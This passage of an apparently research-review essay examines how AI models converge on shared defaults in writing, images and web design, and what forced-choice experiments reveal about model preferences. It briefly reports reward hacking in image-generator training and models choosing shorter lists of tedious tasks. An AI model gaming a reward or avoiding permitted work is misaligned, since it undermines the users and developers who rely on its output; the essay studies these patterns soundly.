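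The time metaphors from the original project are even more concentrated than the newer ones. Schaeffer and colleagues applied their labeling method to 2,150 answers from 43 of the project's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, followed by a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, collected human answers, which the other studies lack. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people recruited online. For the main comparison, they used one model from each of seven developers, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. They turned each answer into an embedding and measured the average distance between answers, where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

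| Test | Task | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | List creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | Write a chain of up to 20 words, each one prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | Name ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

People's answers varied more than the models' on every test. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the human ones, so reading them one at a time would not reveal the lack of variety. The models scored slightly higher on alternative uses and divergent association, and slightly lower on forward flow.

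Part of the gap on the alternative uses task comes from phrasing. If every model phrases its answers like "using it as a back scratcher", the embeddings will be closer even when the ideas differ. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which cut the gap roughly in half. In the divergent association test, everyone gives ten single words, so phrasing can't explain the gap there.

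Another worry is that some online participants might have used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 people they suspected of being bots and compared the remaining answers with those from earlier in-person studies. The variety was broadly similar in both groups.

On the alternative uses task, a user would get hardly any more variety by switching between companies. The average distance was 0.445 between models from different developers and 0.441 between five versions of Llama, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the system prompt helped more. A prompt that asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the best score raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576. Even a prompt that asked for bland and soulless answers raised it to 0.492. All of these distances were well below the human figure.

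The work tested models from 2024, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing stories or essays. A version of it appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026). It is still the best evidence here that different companies' models resemble one another more than people do, because it compares the models with people who did the same tasks.

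### Telling models apart by style

Despite this similarity, a text usually contains enough clues to identify the model that wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On new answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

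Formatting explains only a little of the classifier's accuracy. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Word choice seems to matter most, because shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced accuracy. The first token alone was enough for about 50%. But when Sun and colleagues had another model rephrase or translate the answers, the classifier still scored above 90%, so the models must also differ in what they include.

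The signature also depends more on the model than on its settings. When the team changed only how a single model sampled its words, a classifier could tell two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a text only 59.8% of the time. Kwon and Zou found the same pattern in their texts without templates, where a simple classifier identified the family in 80.4% of cases and the exact model in 49.6%. The family figure is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the 16 models were Qwens and always answering "Qwen" would have been right about 44% of the time. Random guessing would identify the exact model about 6% of the time.

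A classifier can do this well even if the models are very similar, because it combines many small differences. Suppose one model uses a certain word in 60% of its answers and another uses it in 40%. Guessing from that word alone would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such words that vary independently, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 words about 98%. Two models could both compare time to a river in nearly every answer, and a classifier could still easily tell them apart by the other words they use.

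*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) coins the term "aidiolect" for a model's individual way of writing, by analogy with a person's idiolect. It also describes habits that most models share. For example, a text with few past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns reads less like a story, so if models consistently shifted in this direction, they would share a tendency away from narrative.

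### What shared and distinctive habits are evidence of

Shared defaults may come from shared training, but distinctive ones do not necessarily reveal something about the model itself. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, attributes the similarity between models to overlapping web text and similar architectures and fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. These causes are plausible, but neither paper tests them against one another.

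If causes like these are at work, models would probably share a default whether or not they had a preference. The contemplative essays that 20 models from ten companies wrote are therefore weak evidence of a preference, about as weak as the river metaphor.

A distinctive habit is weak evidence of a model's character. It must come from something particular to that model, but this could just be an unusual dataset. DeepSeek's Fortran and Qwen's exam questions, for example, are distinctive, but neither suggests much about the model's character.

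Distinctive writing habits would be better evidence of learned dispositions if they went together with other traits. Sun and colleagues had language models describe the differences in style, and the models described ChatGPT's explanations as detailed and in-depth and Claude's answers as more concise and direct. Researchers could test whether a model that writes directly is also direct in other ways, such as when it responds to a user's bad plan. A classifier's accuracy cannot answer that question because it only shows that differences exist.

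A habit that is distinctive to one model can also become shared. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers inherits many of its habits. If other developers train their models on a popular chatbot's output, an unusual phrase it uses can become common to all of those models. The number of models that share a habit today is therefore a poor guide to where it began.

### The kitsch argument

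*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) explains the sameness more specifically. It argues that language models asked to make art generally produce kitsch, and that this follows almost necessarily from how developers train them. The paper takes its criteria from Tomas Kulka's book *Kitsch and Art*. Kitsch evokes emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as love or nostalgia. It shows its subject competently but conventionally, so that people recognize it at once, and it adds little to their existing associations with the subject. For example, a fridge magnet of the Eiffel Tower pleases people because it reminds them of Paris, regardless of how well it is sculpted.

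Klinge and colleagues connect these features to training. Learning to predict the next word favors phrases and themes common in the training text, which leads to conventional form and familiar emotions. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then favors whatever many people like. They also say a model that samples words has no artistic intention and therefore nothing of its own to communicate.

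The claim about intention is the least useful. If a lack of intention is enough to make something kitsch, everything a model writes is kitsch by definition, and reading the text could never show otherwise. Klinge and colleagues consider software agents that generate an inner monologue before they write, but reply that the monologue is also kitsch because a model generated it, which assumes the conclusion they are arguing for.

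Next-word prediction may lead to kitsch when the prompt calls for a touching story, but it does not do so in general. A model learns which words are likely in a given context, so after a strange opening, a strange continuation can be the likely one. The texts that Kwon and Zou collected include exam questions and long attempts at contest problems, which are conventional but hardly sentimental.

The best support for the argument is Zhang and colleagues' finding that human raters tend to prefer typical wording. But kitsch would then depend on who the raters are and what developers ask them to reward, and a developer could change both. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine a training method that would fix the problem, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

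A pilot study tested whether readers find GPT-4o's stories kitschier than competition winners. GPT-4o summarized the premises of ten stories of about 500 words that had won a flash fiction competition, then wrote a new story from each premise without access to the original. Sixty people read the stories in pairs, without being told who wrote them, and picked the kitschier one. They chose GPT-4o's story 50.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

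People meant different things by "kitsch". In the main study, 101 new participants first chose the definition they agreed with most.

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Participants | Share of votes calling GPT-4o's story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky or niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The top two definitions match Kulka's criteria, and readers who chose them clearly found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. Almost half of the participants chose another definition, and they more often picked the human story as kitschier. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o's stories struck readers as more sentimental and easier to read, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

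The team's method may have contributed to this. In one of the original stories, a man named Tom drinks on a park bench, and in another passage he stands drunk in a playground and screams his daughter's name. GPT-4o summarized the premise as a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", which reduced the scenes to a list of strong emotions before it began its own version. In that version, a father clutches a dead girl's stuffed lion, and the story ends with "a flicker of resolve". A fairer comparison would give the same summaries to human writers and see how sentimental their stories were. The test also covers only ten pairs of stories and one model from 2024, and because the premises were given, it can't show what GPT-4o would write if it chose the subject itself.

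Readers preferred GPT-4o's story to the human one in 67% of the comparisons, even though the human stories had all won a competition. The preference held whichever definition of kitsch readers had chosen. Among those who defined kitsch as easy reading, it was stronger when they had judged GPT-4o's story to be the kitschier of the two.

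## Whether visual defaults give way to instructions

Klinge and colleagues never asked GPT-4o to leave out the sentiment, so their stories can't show how hard that default is to override. A default that persists after a plain request to drop it is better evidence of a learned disposition than one that disappears, which only fills gaps in the prompt. Pictures and web pages suit this test because anyone can see whether they have the requested blur or blue background.

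### Requests for unattractive pictures

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked ten image generators for pictures that most people would consider bad. They drew 300 captions at random from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions. For each caption, they picked two to four of 12 visual features, such as lighting, color and detail. A language model then worked descriptions of how a bad picture looks on those features into the caption, using the guidelines for human raters from another dataset, VisionReward. For example, a request for a pizza became a request for a blurry, noisy and flat picture of a pizza.

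Each generator made one picture from the ordinary caption and a second from a version that asked for an unattractive picture. A large Qwen model then judged which picture better fit the unattractive version, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters. The test was easy to pass, since even a slight improvement counted as a success. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux Dev generator that developers trained further on scores for general attractiveness and fit with the prompt, did notably badly. In about 64% of cases, its second picture fit the request for an unattractive picture no better than its first.

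The team also scored the pictures with HPSv3, an image reward model that usually gives scores between 0 and 15. They gave it the ordinary caption each time, so a generator that followed the unattractive request should score low in the last column.

| Generator | Further tuning | Score, ordinary caption | Score, unattractive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | General appeal | 11.3 | 7.1 |
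| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, PickScore version | General appeal | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Flux Dev | Probably some for appeal | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal and fit with the prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
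| Nano Banana (Google) | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Tuning for general appeal made two generators much less responsive to instructions. DanceFlux's average HPSv3 score fell by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev, and the PickScore version's fell by 2.8, compared with 5.2 for the untuned model. Playground was an exception. Its score started higher than SDXL's and fell about as far. HPSv3 is a slightly unfair measure for DanceFlux, whose training used an earlier score from the same series, but a separate model's ratings of individual features showed the same pattern. The PickScore version still moved in the right direction about as often as the untuned model, but not as far.

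Developers might defend a polished default by saying it pleases most people. Guo and colleagues accept such a default if an explicit request overrides it. Their figures suggest that a generator can have a polished default and still follow such requests. Flux Dev, Flux Krea and Nano Banana all scored about 12 on ordinary captions, but Nano Banana's score fell three times as far as Flux Dev's when the request changed.

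Requests for negative emotions gave similar results. The team wrote 30 prompts that were neutral except for one word, which they set to happy, sad, fearful or angry. BLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, scored each face for the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 on happy faces but only 0.27 on angry, 0.33 on fearful and 0.36 on sad ones, and it often produced a neutral or even cheerful face when the prompt called for a negative emotion. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 on all four emotions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, included as an untuned comparison, scored 0.89 on anger.

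### How average ratings become a house look

Aesthetic reward models explain much of this polish. Like reward models for text, they learn from people's choices between pairs, in this case pairs of images, and developers may first discard the pairs that people disagree about. For HPSv3, raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Raters might disagree about whether a sharp photograph is better than a deliberately grainy one, so that pair would be discarded, but a pair with a sharp photograph and a botched one would be kept. The reward model could then learn to penalize grain without training on any examples where someone wanted it.

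Next, the reward model learns to give each picture a single score, r. In the usual method, the gap between two scores predicts how many people prefer one picture to the other:

share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose 70% of raters prefer glossy pictures to grainy ones. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would be the same if every rater chose the glossy picture 70% of the time, so the gap does not show whether a minority of raters prefers grainy pictures.

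Finally, developers train the generator to produce pictures with high scores. If they use the same kind of penalty as for language models, with strength β, the fully trained generator's odds are

odds of gloss after = odds of gloss before × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

A generator that starts out making glossy and grainy pictures equally often would make glossy ones 70% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5 and almost 99% at β = 0.2. With a weak penalty, nearly every picture would have a look that three in ten people would have rejected. Rewards can entrench verbal habits in chatbots in much the same way.

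A second score for fit with the prompt, such as the one in DanceFlux's training, should in principle protect unusual requests. But few prompts ask for something ugly, and on ordinary prompts the two scores rarely conflict, so a generator can do well on both by making everything look polished.

Training can also push the look beyond what raters liked. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to each reward covering only part of what makes a picture good. In an experiment in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), researchers adjusted the starting noise of animal pictures to raise only an aesthetic score. As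 that score rose, the pictures' scores from two other reward models steadily fell. The experiment did not change the generator itself, but training on the same score could exploit the same flaw.

### How reward models score pictures that match the prompt

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. They gave each one a request for an unattractive picture, along with a pair of pictures, and checked whether the one that fit the request got the higher score. BLIP and a similar model called CLIP, both trained only to match pictures with text, were right in 96.5% and 91.3% of pairs. All six reward models did worse. PickScore was right in 85.1% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 56.5% and HPSv3 in only 38.1%, so HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to a conventionally attractive picture that didn't fit the request.

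Four of the reward models, including HPSv2.1, are based on CLIP or BLIP. Those base models could handle the requests, so the reward models probably didn't fail because of the requests' complexity. This argument is weaker for HPSv3, which is not one of the four.

In another test, the team made a picture of a happy face and edited it to look sad, angry or afraid, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy version higher 81% of the time, while HPSv2 did so only 30% of the time. DanceFlux's reward came from the HPSv2 series, so its poor results on angry faces may have grown from a fairly mild bias, much as a 70% majority can turn into 99% of the output.

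HPSv3 also gave low scores to human work. The team collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. Even when the prompt described the photographer's style, the clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. Some of that gap may exist because HPSv3 scores generated images higher in general. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. That average would have ranked tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025.

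A conference poster for the project, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026), compares DanceFlux with Flux Krea on socially critical prompts, including a soldier kneeling under a blood-red sky and a masked child by a polluted river. In the team's judgment, Flux Krea kept the criticism and DanceFlux turned it into something polished. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in a million.

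This result is less striking given that DanceFlux also had the higher average on ordinary captions, 13.9 against 12.1, so HPSv3 would probably score its pictures higher on most subjects. The 20 pairs show that following the prompt raised Flux Krea's scores too little to offset DanceFlux's polish, but not that HPSv3 penalizes social criticism in particular. Flux Krea also started from a rawer version of the model than DanceFlux did, so the two differ in more than their rewards.

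### Whose taste the defaults match

An average rating depends on who does the rating, and almost 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar skew in 19 models that can describe and judge images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had the models rate the appeal of 31,220 pictures as positive, normal or negative, and compared their answers with those of 438 people. When no viewer was specified, 17 of the 19 models gave ratings closer to women's than to men's. Among age groups, 17 were closest to people aged 22 to 25, and among education groups, 17 were closest to people who had been to university.

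These counts don't show how much closer the models were to one group than to another. The oldest raters were 40, so we don't know how well the models match the taste of 60-year-olds. Which group the models are closer to also depends on the question. When asked to name the emotion a picture evokes, 17 models were closer to women by default, but 17 were closer to men once the prompt stated the viewer's gender. The study also tested how models judge pictures, which may differ from how they make them.

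In *Draw an Ugly Person*, Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 13 words that ChatGPT associated with ugliness, such as "arrogant", "bitter" and "asymmetrical". They then had ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Midjourney draw a person with each trait, a person with the opposite trait, and a person with the trait "within the context of ugliness", for a total of 624 images. The people with unpleasant traits were mostly men, and for 12 of the 13 words, at least 10 of the 16 images showed white people. Mentioning ugliness made the people older. In the images for "arrogant", the number of young adults fell from 11 to 3 and the number of seniors rose from 1 to 5. The people with opposite traits were nearly all young adults.

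When asked for ugliness, the generators complied but replaced one stock person with another, using a new default for everything the prompt left open. Each group has only 16 images, and the researchers judged age and ethnicity by eye, so the exact counts matter less than the general direction. The cause is also unclear. White men may be overrepresented in the training pictures, or developers may have trained the models to avoid unflattering pictures of minorities.

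### Generated web pages

Language models can also design web pages by writing code. Because code can specify an exact color or font, it is easy to check whether a model followed instructions. In October 2025 Anthropic published Rajasekaran's *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, a guide to getting less generic designs from Claude. According to Rajasekaran, Claude tends towards safe choices without guidance, such as the Inter typeface, purple gradients on white and predictable layouts. Rajasekaran recommends giving Claude instructions on typography, color, motion and backgrounds, sources of inspiration such as code editor color themes, and a list of defaults to avoid.

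The guide gives three examples of pages made with and without such a prompt, but it does not measure how much the designs vary. The prompt includes a warning that Claude still tends to converge on certain choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk, so telling the model to avoid Inter can lead it to another default. OpenAI also says GPT-5.4 tends to produce generic designs when it has no clear instructions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results*.

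A later guide, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, describes a "consistent default house style" with a warm cream background, headlines in a serif typeface such as Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair, some words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. The style appears in slide decks as well as web pages. Anthropic considers it suitable for a hotel or a portfolio but a poor fit for finance or healthcare. Rajasekaran had suggested Fraunces and Playfair, among others, as alternatives to generic fonts, though the overlap could be a coincidence.

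Anthropic calls this default persistent. Instructions such as "don't use cream" or "make it clean and minimal" tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety. Anthropic says two approaches work reliably. The user can give an exact specification, such as five shades from silver-gray to near-black with a square sans-serif typeface, or can ask for four design directions and pick one before the model starts building.

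*Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* gives nearly the same advice, but it says only that this model "may settle into" a default style and names no colors. The guides to two newer models, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, do not list a visual default among the behaviors to watch for. The habit may have faded, or Anthropic may have had more pressing things to cover. The company's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, still includes Rajasekaran's prompt.

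The house style resembles Anthropic's own branding, especially in its colors. The default cream, about RGB (244, 241, 234), falls between two colors in the company's *Brand Guidelines*, a light background of (250, 249, 245) and a light gray of (232, 230, 220). The usual terracotta accent is an even closer match. Anthropic's published web design instructions for Claude, which Tessl reproduces as *Frontend Design*, describe it as close to #D97757, the exact code of the brand's orange, and warn that the color can reveal that a page was generated. The typography matches less well, because the brand uses the sans-serif Poppins for headings and the serif Lora for body text.

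Claude may have learned these colors from the company's own pages, or from raters who liked them. But the same file attributes the cream-and-terracotta look to AI-generated design in general, so the branding may not fully explain it. The file also lists other common looks, such as a near-black page with one acid-green accent, and calls them all "defaults rather than choices". Anthropic's page for the plugin that contains these instructions shows more than 1.1 million installations. Many pages made with Claude are therefore prompted, and a page without the cream background doesn't show that the default has gone.

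### Ruling out inability

An image generator that fails to draw a grieving face when asked may be unable to, so an experimenter has to show that it can before treating the failure as evidence of a preference.

The evidence of DanceFlux's ability is indirect. Other generators could draw angry faces, and Flux Dev did so better than DanceFlux, so the model that DanceFlux came from had at least some of the ability. But further training can destroy an ability as well as override it. Guo and colleagues found that DanceFlux usually failed when a neutral prompt mentioned the emotion in only one place. Researchers could describe an emotion such as grief at greater length and see whether the face changes. If it does, the ability is still there, and the amount of description needed would roughly measure the strength of the default.

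A picture that follows a style instruction can also be misleading about what the model has learned. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that artistic styles are responses to particular material, technological and ideological conditions, and that a model that learns from the pictures without those conditions picks up only surface features. If so, a generator could fill a picture with Cubist angles on request and still be unable to work out how a Cubist would paint a new subject.

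Claude can build a cold gray page when the instructions specify one, so inability doesn't explain its cream pages. Its response to "don't use cream" looks more like habit, with the model switching to the next most likely palette. If it preferred warm colors, we would expect it to replace cream with sand or ivory, or to add a warm accent to a gray page. Anthropic does not report which palettes replace cream, but anyone with access to the model could find out by running the same brief a few hundred times.

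DanceFlux's glossy style is good evidence of a learned disposition. It appears in pictures of food, faces and war, often against the instructions, and tuning for general appeal is a likely cause. It is not evidence of a preference, because DanceFlux was never tested on a choice between two pictures, and this kind of generator has no way to make one. HPSv3 does rank pictures against each other, and fairly consistently, but its scores predict what raters would like, and the result has no consequences for HPSv3.

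## What models choose when offered alternatives

In a forced-choice test, a language model must choose one option from each of many pairs, and the experimenter builds a ranking from the results. The experimenter can also have the model carry out the options it picks.

### From pairs to a ranking

Most of these experiments use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that ranks competitors from their match results. It gives each option a score and converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen over the other. Image reward models use the same formula for raters' choices. Researchers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable, then often multiply them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. The table converts some Elo gaps into probabilities.

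| Elo gap | Chance that the model picks the higher-scoring option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |

Wang and colleagues added a separate term for position to correct for models' bias towards the first or second option. The bias was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, which favored the first of two work tasks by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 when the tasks are equally attractive.

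Suppose a model favors the first option by 400 points and task A over task B by 200 points. It will pick A 97% of the time when A comes first and 24% of the time when A comes second. Across both orders, it picks A about 60% of the time, which looks like a gap of only 74 points if position is ignored. Including the position term recovers the full 200 points. This works less well when the position bias is extreme, because almost every choice then follows position and provides little information about the tasks.

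A ranking is also only relative, so the model might still decline its top task if it could. The forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences?* fixes the score for doing nothing at zero, so a task with a positive score ranks above opting out. The task scores for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same signs but sometimes very different sizes. The scores also changed when the models had to reply in a structured format instead of free text.

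### A preference for the questions behind the free essays

Wang and colleagues, who collected the contemplative essays, also had their 20 models choose between pairs of questions. Each model named the question it preferred on the first line of its reply, then answered it. The questions came from ten categories. Nine of them, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment, each had 20 questions from Quora. For the 20 questions in the tenth category, which the team called "leisure", Llama 3.3 70B read essays from the models' free writing and wrote a casual question that could have prompted each one. For example, it turned an essay on fungi into a question about what makes fungi so special.

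Each question was paired only with the question of the same number in each other category. With 45 pairings of categories and 20 questions per category, every model made 900 choices. Leisure questions rated highest for nearly all of the models, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining a concept and troubleshooting came next, and requests for recommendations and ethical judgments came near the bottom. The gap between a model's highest-rated and lowest-rated categories was typically more than 600 points.

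This evidence comes closest so far to linking a default with a preference. Models wrote essays on certain subjects when nobody specified one, and they also picked those subjects over others when offered alternatives.

Familiarity could still explain the result if models tend to pick whatever they can answer fluently. They would have to have learned this tendency, because sampling alone does not produce it. The probability of writing "A" on the first line is the total probability of all the replies that begin with "A". It makes no difference whether one reply holds most of that probability or a thousand share it equally.

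The leisure questions also differ from the real ones in ways unrelated to contemplation. A language model wrote them, and they rarely risk upsetting anyone. In a wider set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A question whose honest answer the asker would not welcome scored 310 points lower, so a model would choose it over a similar question without that feature only about 14% of the time. Obscenity lowered the score by 463 points. Perhaps the leisure questions win because they are safe, which would also help explain why ethical judgments do badly. A fairer test would compare the leisure questions with equally harmless questions that Llama wrote about practical subjects.

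Two details of the design weaken the link between the result and each model's own defaults. First, all 20 models saw the same 20 leisure questions, so for nearly every model, most of the questions must have come from other models' essays. Second, the models chose only between questions, and a model that picks the fungi question can still answer it like an encyclopedia. The result therefore concerns the essays' subjects more than their contemplative tone, which was the stronger default.

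Familiarity or safety could also explain the choice, so a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of a preference seems more reasonable than 8. Researchers could get a higher ratio by asking for a much longer answer to the leisure question than to the practical one.

### Short lists, long lists and cycles

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of work by offering each model a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with exactly twice as many items in the longer one. The model then completed the version it chose. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, inventing silly expansions of acronyms and writing metaphors for abstract ideas. Most lists ran from 5 or 10 items up to 80 or 160, and each model made 900 choices.

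Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text, so a simple dislike of long answers can't explain the difference. This difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among the nine that always reason before they answer (a correlation of 0.83).

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and think that training does not easily explain it, since developers want models to do dull work. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, have right answers. If a model gets 1% of conversions wrong, its chance of producing a perfect list is 45% for 80 items and only 20% for 160. A model that has learned to avoid mistakes would therefore choose the shorter list. However, more capable models probably make fewer such mistakes, so this account does not easily explain why their aversion is stronger.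 Testing models on long creative tasks with strict rules, such as writing 100 metaphors without the letter e, would help to separate the effect of dullness from that of the risk of error.

The team also looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and then C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Position bias explains some of this. If a model always picked the first option, random ordering would turn a quarter of all trios into cycles. Without the models that had strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was weak enough to be chance. In a similar test on work tasks from different industries, the trend mostly disappeared without those models.

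Even if a model's choices contained no cycles, that would not show that the model wants anything. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option also makes choices without cycles. Without consistency there is no ranking to explain, but either a preference or a fixed habit can produce consistency.

### Task preferences across versions of Claude

Anthropic measures its models' task preferences before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, describes a 50-round tournament among 3,600 realistic tasks. The model chose between pairs of tasks, and Anthropic used these choices to calculate an Elo score for each task. The table describes the 20 highest-rated tasks for five models.

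| Model | Kinds of task it rated highest |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High-stakes ethical dilemmas; urgent debugging; creative and intellectual tasks, such as writing a villanelle |
| Claude Mythos Preview | High-stakes ethical and personal dilemmas; AI introspection; inventing worlds and languages |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AI alignment and introspection; hard debugging and proofs; urgent creative and technical tasks |
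| Claude Opus 4.8 | Urgent debugging; rigorous mathematics and statistics; technical explanations |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stories and invented worlds and languages; urgent mathematical and technical problems; AI alignment and introspection |

Mythos 5's favorites included a problem about coloring graphs and a request to help write a video game scene in which the player corners a necromancer and she starts to talk. Harmful requests ranked lowest, such as one asking how to ruin a rival laboratory's chemicals without leaving a trace.

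Anthropic also varied one property of a task at a time and compared each version with a fixed set of other tasks. Mythos 5 preferred tasks that call for invention over retrieving information more strongly than any other model tested, and its preference kept rising with the amount of invention required, up to the top of the scale. This preference doesn't show that its inventions are varied, since a model could choose to write a story at every opportunity and name the heroine Elara each time.

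Creative work is prominent in the list for Mythos 5 but missing from the one for Opus 4.8, so a taste measured in one Claude model may not hold for the next. However, the lists cover only 20 of 3,600 tasks, and small changes in score could reorder the top. The earlier Mythos Preview also favored inventing worlds and languages, so the change is not a steady trend and may reflect the Mythos line of models more than release date.

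By contrast, all five models show an aversion to harmful tasks. Anthropic trains directly for harmlessness but has no obvious reason to train for a love of invented languages. If the creative preference is a by-product of training, it is not surprising that it is less consistent across models than the aversion to harm. Attitudes to tone have also changed. Every model in the June comparison scored worse on the warmth measure with insulting requests than with slightly warm ones, but Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 shows no aversion to tasks requested in a cold or contemptuous tone.

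None of this rules out a preference, since a preference only has to be a disposition of one trained model. But it does count against treating "Claude" as a single character whose tastes persist from version to version. The opinions a model expresses can also shift within one version. In three simulated therapy sessions that Anthropic picked as illustrations, prolonged pressure led Mythos 5 to express opinions far from its usual ones, including a wish for the company to thank it by name. Such drift was rare in the company's tests, but Anthropic has no measure of how well the preferences it elicits carry over to ordinary use.

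### Songs and music videos

In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between works of art, using 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six audio models compared songs by the same group, and 28 versions of vision models compared the videos with the sound off. The team presented each pair five times in each order and withheld titles and popularity figures.

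The audio models agreed very little. The most similar pair of models had a rank correlation of 0.526, and several pairs were close to zero or negative. Kendall's W measures agreement among all the models at once and is 1 when every ranking is identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 across the girl groups for songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos.

These two ranges are not directly comparable because W depends on the number of judges. W averages about 0.17 for six judges who rank at random, and about 0.04 for 28. The formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1) converts W for m judges to the average correlation between pairs of judges. This gives −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos, so the models do agree much more about videos.

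Low agreement about songs could mean that the models prefer different songs, or that they barely distinguish between two songs by the same group. Comparing each model's rankings from different days would help separate these explanations. Agreement about videos is high partly because the 28 versions come from only five model families, but there were also strong correlations between families.

The models' rankings of songs also did little to predict their rankings of the matching videos. When the team averaged the rankings across models, the correlation between songs and videos ranged from −0.22 to 0.48 and was clearly different from zero for only one girl group, Twice. This suggests that there is no general "machine taste" that would let an observer predict one ranking from the other. It doesn't show that any single model has inconsistent taste, because the audio and vision models are different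 networks.

The prompts asked about qualities such as melody, production, cinematography and editing, so the models may have been judging quality as a critic would, without having favorites of their own. Their choices also had no consequences for them. The shared visual rankings are therefore closer to an image reward model's scores than to preferences in the full sense.

### What the choices predict

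If a model has preferences, they should help predict what it does in other situations. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared four models' answers about general principles with their decisions in specific scenarios, and found that a minor change in prompt format could often reverse the choice.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether a model's decisions fit any single set of preferences. They gave medical cases to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. In a separate prompt, the model had to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. At a 30% chance of illness, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the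 model should defer. The team inferred the penalties that best explained the models' decisions.

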